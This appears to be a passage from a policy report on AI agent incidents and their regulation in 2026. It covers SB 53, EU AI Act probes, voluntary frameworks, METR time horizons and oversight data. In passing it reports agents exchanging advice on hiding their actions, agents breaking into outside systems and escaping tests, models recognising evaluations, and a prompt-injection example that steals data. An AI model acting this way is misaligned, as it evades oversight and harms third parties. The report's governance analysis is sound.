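In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to a survey of official initiatives in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train the very largest models and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

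SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

Its threshold for reporting an incident is higher, though. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

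The agents on DseWiki exchanged advice on hiding what they did, so they may have met the first part of that description. It would be much harder to show that swapping answers to research questions made a catastrophe more likely. In the Medicare case, the agent caused no known injuries, and the damage was far below the threshold. The Midas Project's view that US transparency laws would not have covered the wiki therefore looks right for SB 53, which probably would not have covered the Medicare case either.

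A developer that must report an incident has 15 days from discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to state officials, who can keep it confidential. Like the EU rules, this law does not require the developer to tell the operator of an affected website.

SB 53 also holds developers to their own published frameworks. This requirement is only as useful as the frameworks' wording, which developers can leave open to dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

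### Official investigations

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) called this an investigation, but the spokesperson it quoted spoke of "monitoring the situation closely", which falls short of a formal case.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the AI Office followed up with compulsory requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations, because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Commission had also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss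 of control, according to its page on the panel.

The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January over the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's tests, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This suggests that the Commission could get around the research exemption by examining how a company managed its risks, without having to treat the experiment itself as a product.

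The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also penalise incomplete answers. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers access to models and the appointment of independent experts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation would give EU investigators legal rights that METR lacked when it studied the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI's terms.

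Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required about a May incident, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. If the Commission maintains that the Act required this report, it is interpreting the reporting duty to cover testing. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, but Stanciuc's account of the planned proceedings names only OpenAI and Anthropic.

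Outside the EU, California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face breach, and 15 US states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. In Australia, investigations into the Medicare breach were still under way in late September.

### Voluntary rules in Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and data before it starts work, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. Nobody checks whether organisations follow this advice, but they remain responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do.

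The framework would help the cartridge shop, which has to choose its agent's permissions and can act on the advice this week. It is less useful to a wiki moderator, because it provides no way to contact a company the moderator cannot identify.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents. It asked for comments on how to identify agents and control what they may access, using methods that companies already apply to employees and ordinary software. NIST does not enforce its standards and guidance, but the standards could become binding if large customers or government buyers put them into contracts, as they often do with security rules.

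On 29 September 2026, AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and appoint outside auditors by 31 December.

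Of these voluntary measures, outside audits most directly address the causes of the 2026 incidents, since most of those incidents began inside a company with weak isolation and incomplete monitoring. An auditor could ask whether anyone watches a training run that has internet access. But the companies hire the auditors, and minimum standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. Until then, it is hard to know what findings would cause a company to fail an audit.

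### New duties for agents, or better use of existing law

The case for new binding duties rests on gaps in current law. The AI Act's reporting duty depends on the model's status and the severity of the harm, and SB 53's applies only to something close to a disaster. Neither duty suits cases where an agent does modest damage to a third party while its developer is still testing it. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said there was no "clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Euronews, 2026).

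New duties could also require companies to prevent incidents, not only report them. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can respond to a ban on one model by switching to another, and suggested that regulators specify possible safeguards, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes a safety problem. In the US, a bipartisan bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Such powers could work for a model on a company's servers, but not for an OpenClaw agent running an open model on someone's laptop.

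Some governments have already written rules for agents. China's internet regulator has issued some, as Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) notes.

The argument against writing separate rules for agents is that "AI agent" has no settled meaning. The Commission observes that people use the term inconsistently, and argues that the Act's definitions of systems and models are enough to cover agents. A legal definition could be too narrow to cover the next kind of product, or so broad that it covers every chatbot with a search tool. In its policy statement *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI asks for rules that are "flexible enough to adapt". The company would benefit from lighter rules, but agents are still hard to define.

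Adjusting existing law is also quicker than passing a new one. The Commission could state that the reporting duty covers internal testing, and the code's drafters could add near misses to what signatories report. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. Before those powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Additional reporting duties would achieve little if the office cannot examine the reports it already receives.

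Lawmakers could require companies to warn site operators without first settling the dispute over definitions. Any company that discovers its software has entered or altered someone else's system without permission could be required to tell the owner within, for example, five days. This rule would cover agents, crawlers and simple scripts, and could be part of the AI Act or general computer-security law. Companies would object that some early warnings will be wrong, but they could send a short first notice stating that it may be wrong.

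Under such a rule, Services Australia would have been notified by 17 August. The rule would have helped DseWiki less, because OpenAI may not have known about the posts for weeks. To help in cases like that, lawmakers would also have to require developers to monitor their agents, or to make those agents identify themselves to the sites they visit.

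## How the gaps change as agents take on longer tasks

Lawmakers usually need years to write new duties, and agents are taking on longer tasks in the meantime. At the end of the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues predict that divided responsibility, the unsettled rules for agents on websites and the lack of agent-specific evaluations "will gain importance as capabilities increase". They do not test this forecast, which depends on four premises:

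- Agents take on longer tasks.
- People check a smaller share of what agents do.
- More of the agents' actions affect outsiders.
- Disclosure and control improve more slowly than the agents do.

### What a time horizon measures

METR gives the same tasks to AI models and skilled people. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

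A rise in the time horizon from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than a doubling every 3.6 months, but METR used different tasks for the two figures. Over a year, the horizon grows tenfold at the 3.6-month rate and sevenfold at the 4.2-month rate.

The growth rate of agents' time horizons is better established than their exact length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

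Long horizons are especially uncertain because there are few long tasks to measure them with. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January prediction, though it comes from newer tasks.

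Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth may have been easier to achieve than it appears on the chart.

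### Longer tasks outside the benchmark

Most of this evidence comes from work that a computer can grade. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that the acceleration may not be general. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a trustworthy shop or deciding whether an angry customer deserves a refund also takes judgement, so time horizons measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to agents that do such work.

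Even in AI companies, where much of the work is programming, agents manage shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time, the estimated length was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times that found at Google. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capabilities, not from METR's tests of the same models, and acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

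The gap looks smaller at a lower success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to a 50% horizon of a few hours, perhaps a ninth of METR's highest figure. The success rate was 23% in March, so agents are taking on longer tasks in real work too, though from a much lower starting point.

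### How long people leave agents alone

A 27-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for a person, not how long anyone lets an agent work unsupervised. An agent may finish the task faster or fail. The most detailed data on actual use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026.

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

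METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, although it cautions that METR's horizon and the length of turns in practice are not directly comparable. Users who keep turns short may also be prudent, because a model with a five-hour horizon fails at half of all five-hour tasks.

The study gives some support to the premise that people check fewer steps:

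- New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%.
- Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.
- Among businesses using the API, a person was involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

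Experienced users seem to stop approving every step and watch for problems instead. This can be good supervision if they interrupt at the right moments, but the rates do not show whether they do. Claude Code also provides some checks itself, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The approval figures are probably out of date. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans, according to Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, software reviews the agent's actions so the user does not have to approve each one.

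Anthropic supported the change with a test of 1,053 developers who were paid to take part. Partway through a session, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Developers might be more careful with their own files, but the difference is very large. Human approval of every step can be such a weak check that removing it sacrifices little safety, provided a better check replaces it.

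### More contact with outsiders

It is harder to establish whether longer tasks affect more outsiders. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that businesses' agents made through its API. Claude judged only 0.8% of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Even if irreversible actions are a small share of tool calls, they can matter in a long run. If they were spread evenly, an agent making 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. In practice, an agent that emails customers takes irreversible actions more often than one that only edits files, so the risk depends more on the job than on the number of calls.

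Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields where mistakes have more serious consequences. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents, though an experiment may never reach customers. In a later analysis, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Many of those agents probably work for the projects' own maintainers, so the figure does not measure how many maintainers receive unwanted contributions, as Shambaugh did.

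Web traffic would be a more direct measure, but totals such as Cloudflare's do not separate agents from crawlers. Agents that run in a customer's browser, like Perplexity's Comet, may appear in these totals as people. Measuring the growth of agent traffic would require agents to identify themselves, so the lack of identification also makes it hard to tell how quickly the other gaps are growing.

Model developers face a similar obstacle. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session, and it could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample were real. Staff at a business may also review an agent's work after it leaves Anthropic's systems. None of these usage data cover agents that companies are still training or testing, and those agents caused most of the serious incidents of 2026.

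### Errors between one check and the next

A simple model shows why longer tasks could increase the risk. Suppose an agent takes n steps between one check and the next, and each step goes harmfully wrong with probability p. The expected number of unreviewed harmful errors is then:

n × p

If n grows in proportion to the time horizon, it rises about tenfold in a year. To keep np constant, p would have to fall tenfold over the same year, which means halving about every 3.6 months. The table uses invented starting values.

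| Situation | Steps between checks (n) | Harmful errors per step (p) | Expected errors (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| In a year, same error rate | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| In a year, error rate halves every six months | 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| In a year, error rate falls tenfold | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |

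In the third case, the agent makes a quarter as many errors per step, but the expected number of errors per check still rises by a factor of two and a half. The product np gives this expected number even if errors are correlated, as long as p is the average error rate per step. The values in the last column also require errors to be independent.

The weakest assumption is that n grows with the horizon. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's data stayed at about 45 seconds while models improved, which suggests that n hardly changed for typical turns. A better model may also need fewer steps for the same task, and a user can ask an agent to stop for approval every hour, however long the task is.

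The error rate p may also change during a run. An agent can notice and correct its own mistake before anyone is harmed, which lowers p. But a long run gives it more time to lose track of its limits. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to use only the permitted systems was much less effective three turns later. If p rises with length, np grows faster than n.

Longer runs can give people fewer chances to catch errors, even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose a firm replaces ten runs of 200 steps with one run of 2,000 steps. At one error per 1,000 steps, it should expect two errors either way. With the short runs, a person looked at the work after every 200 steps and could correct an error before the agent built on it. With the long run, both errors may have reached customers by the time anyone looks. The switch changes little if nobody checked the short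 runs carefully.

The model also counts all harmful errors equally. Ten misfiled invoices may do less damage than one payment to a fraudster, so a builder who requires approval for payments can reduce the harm even if np stays the same.

Automated review changes the result most. If a reviewer catches a share c of harmful errors in time, the expected number that get through is:

n × p × (1 − c)

At the rates in Anthropic's test, human approval would let through 86.4% of harmful actions and auto mode 11%, nearly an eightfold reduction. If n doubles every 3.6 months and p stays the same, the growth in n would cancel this improvement in about 11 months, and the reviewer or the agent would then have to improve again. This estimate assumes that the reviewer catches an agent's real errors as often as the obvious dangers in the test, which is probably optimistic.

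### Three problems that may move apart

Disclosure and control need not improve or worsen together. Each of the three problems that Staufer and colleagues list responds differently to longer tasks.

Identification is the gap most likely to narrow. Signing each request takes the same effort however long the task runs. Only one product in the Index signed its requests, but a few large companies now sign their agents' requests. Identification does not settle whether a website may refuse an agent, though, and that dispute could intensify as agents act on older and vaguer instructions.

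Responsibility probably becomes more divided as tasks get longer. An agent that buys one cartridge may deal with one shop, while an agent that manages an office's supplies for a year deals with many shops, a payment company and several couriers, and may condense its own history dozens of times. Anyone investigating a wrong order must then collect more records from more companies. Some businesses may prefer agents from companies that also train the model, which would leave fewer parties to ask. That would make the cause easier to find but, as in the DseWiki case, would do little by itself to inform outsiders.

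Longer tasks make agents harder to evaluate. To be 95% confident that the harmful error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent steps without such an error. For 1 in 10,000 they need about 30,000, and a person or an automated system has to judge every step. Comparing agents with humans also takes a lot of time. One human attempt at each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours adds up to 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Some models also recognise tests, and a longer test probably gives them more chances to notice that the setting is artificial.

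As agents do more valuable research, companies also have more reason to treat evidence about them as a trade secret, which can make them less willing to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to information about how AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its broad conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. Commercial pressure does not always have this effect. OpenAI published success rates for its internal agents that same month, and Naam wants Anthropic to do the same.

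### Why the gaps might shrink

Safer agents could make the gaps less important even if nobody closes them. For example, a buyer needs less information about an agent's scaffold if the agent rarely does harm. The newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often in simulations than Mythos 5 did, although part of that improvement may be because they recognised the tests.

Automated review is another reason for optimism because it can examine every step without fatigue. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 prompt-injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for such attacks would very probably be below about 0.4%. If every repeat of a scenario ends the same way, the test provides only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about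 4%.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation. In his example, an outside software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch "model files" before running a test. The command looks routine but runs a second package that steals data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. This also suits long tasks, since a limit on access applies at every step.

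In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a broader reason to doubt that the gaps will grow as fast as capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, a hospital or a bank will not give an agent ten times as much freedom just because its time horizon has grown tenfold. Managers will first have to change procedures, train staff and decide who answers for mistakes. Anthropic's short median turns fit this view.

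However, slow institutions could equally support the forecast of Staufer and colleagues, because the bodies that write standards, enforce laws and investigate incidents are institutions too. Regulators and auditors gain time to prepare if firms adopt agents slowly, but if a few firms adopt them quickly while regulators do not, the gaps widen where those firms operate. AI companies are the clearest example, because they can run a new model in thousands of internal tests before any bank has changed its procedures. Kapoor and colleagues urge institutional reform, so they do not expect the problems to disappear without effort.

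The disagreement is therefore partly about which organisations to watch. The evidence from early 2026 on customers' agents fits gradual adoption, but the incidents from May to July involving the AI companies' own agents fit the forecast better.

### Measurements that would decide between the two views

Several measurements would help to settle the question if companies repeated them on the same products:

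| Measurement | Result that would favour the forecast | Result that would favour its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors that get past all checks, per run | They rise as tasks get longer | They stay level or fall as tasks get longer |
| Steps between effective checks in ordinary use | The median rises, and not only the longest runs | The median stays low while models improve |
| Automated reviewers in independent tests | They miss more on long tasks or against new attacks | They keep catching at least as much |
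| Share of agent visits that a website can identify | It stays low while visits increase | It rises faster than the number of visits |
| Published tests of whole agents | They remain rare and cover only short tasks | Most products have them, including for long tasks |
| Time until an affected outsider hears from the company | It remains weeks or months | It falls to days |

The results could easily be mixed. Websites might recognise most agents by 2028 and still have no evidence of how those agents behave on a week-long task. A fall in reported incidents could mean either that agents cause less harm or that companies and site operators notice less of it.

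Errors per run would be the most informative measurement, but only agent builders and deployers have the logs needed to calculate it. Outsiders could start with the time until notification, which was 83 days for the Medicare portal. They can calculate it for the next incident once both dates are public.
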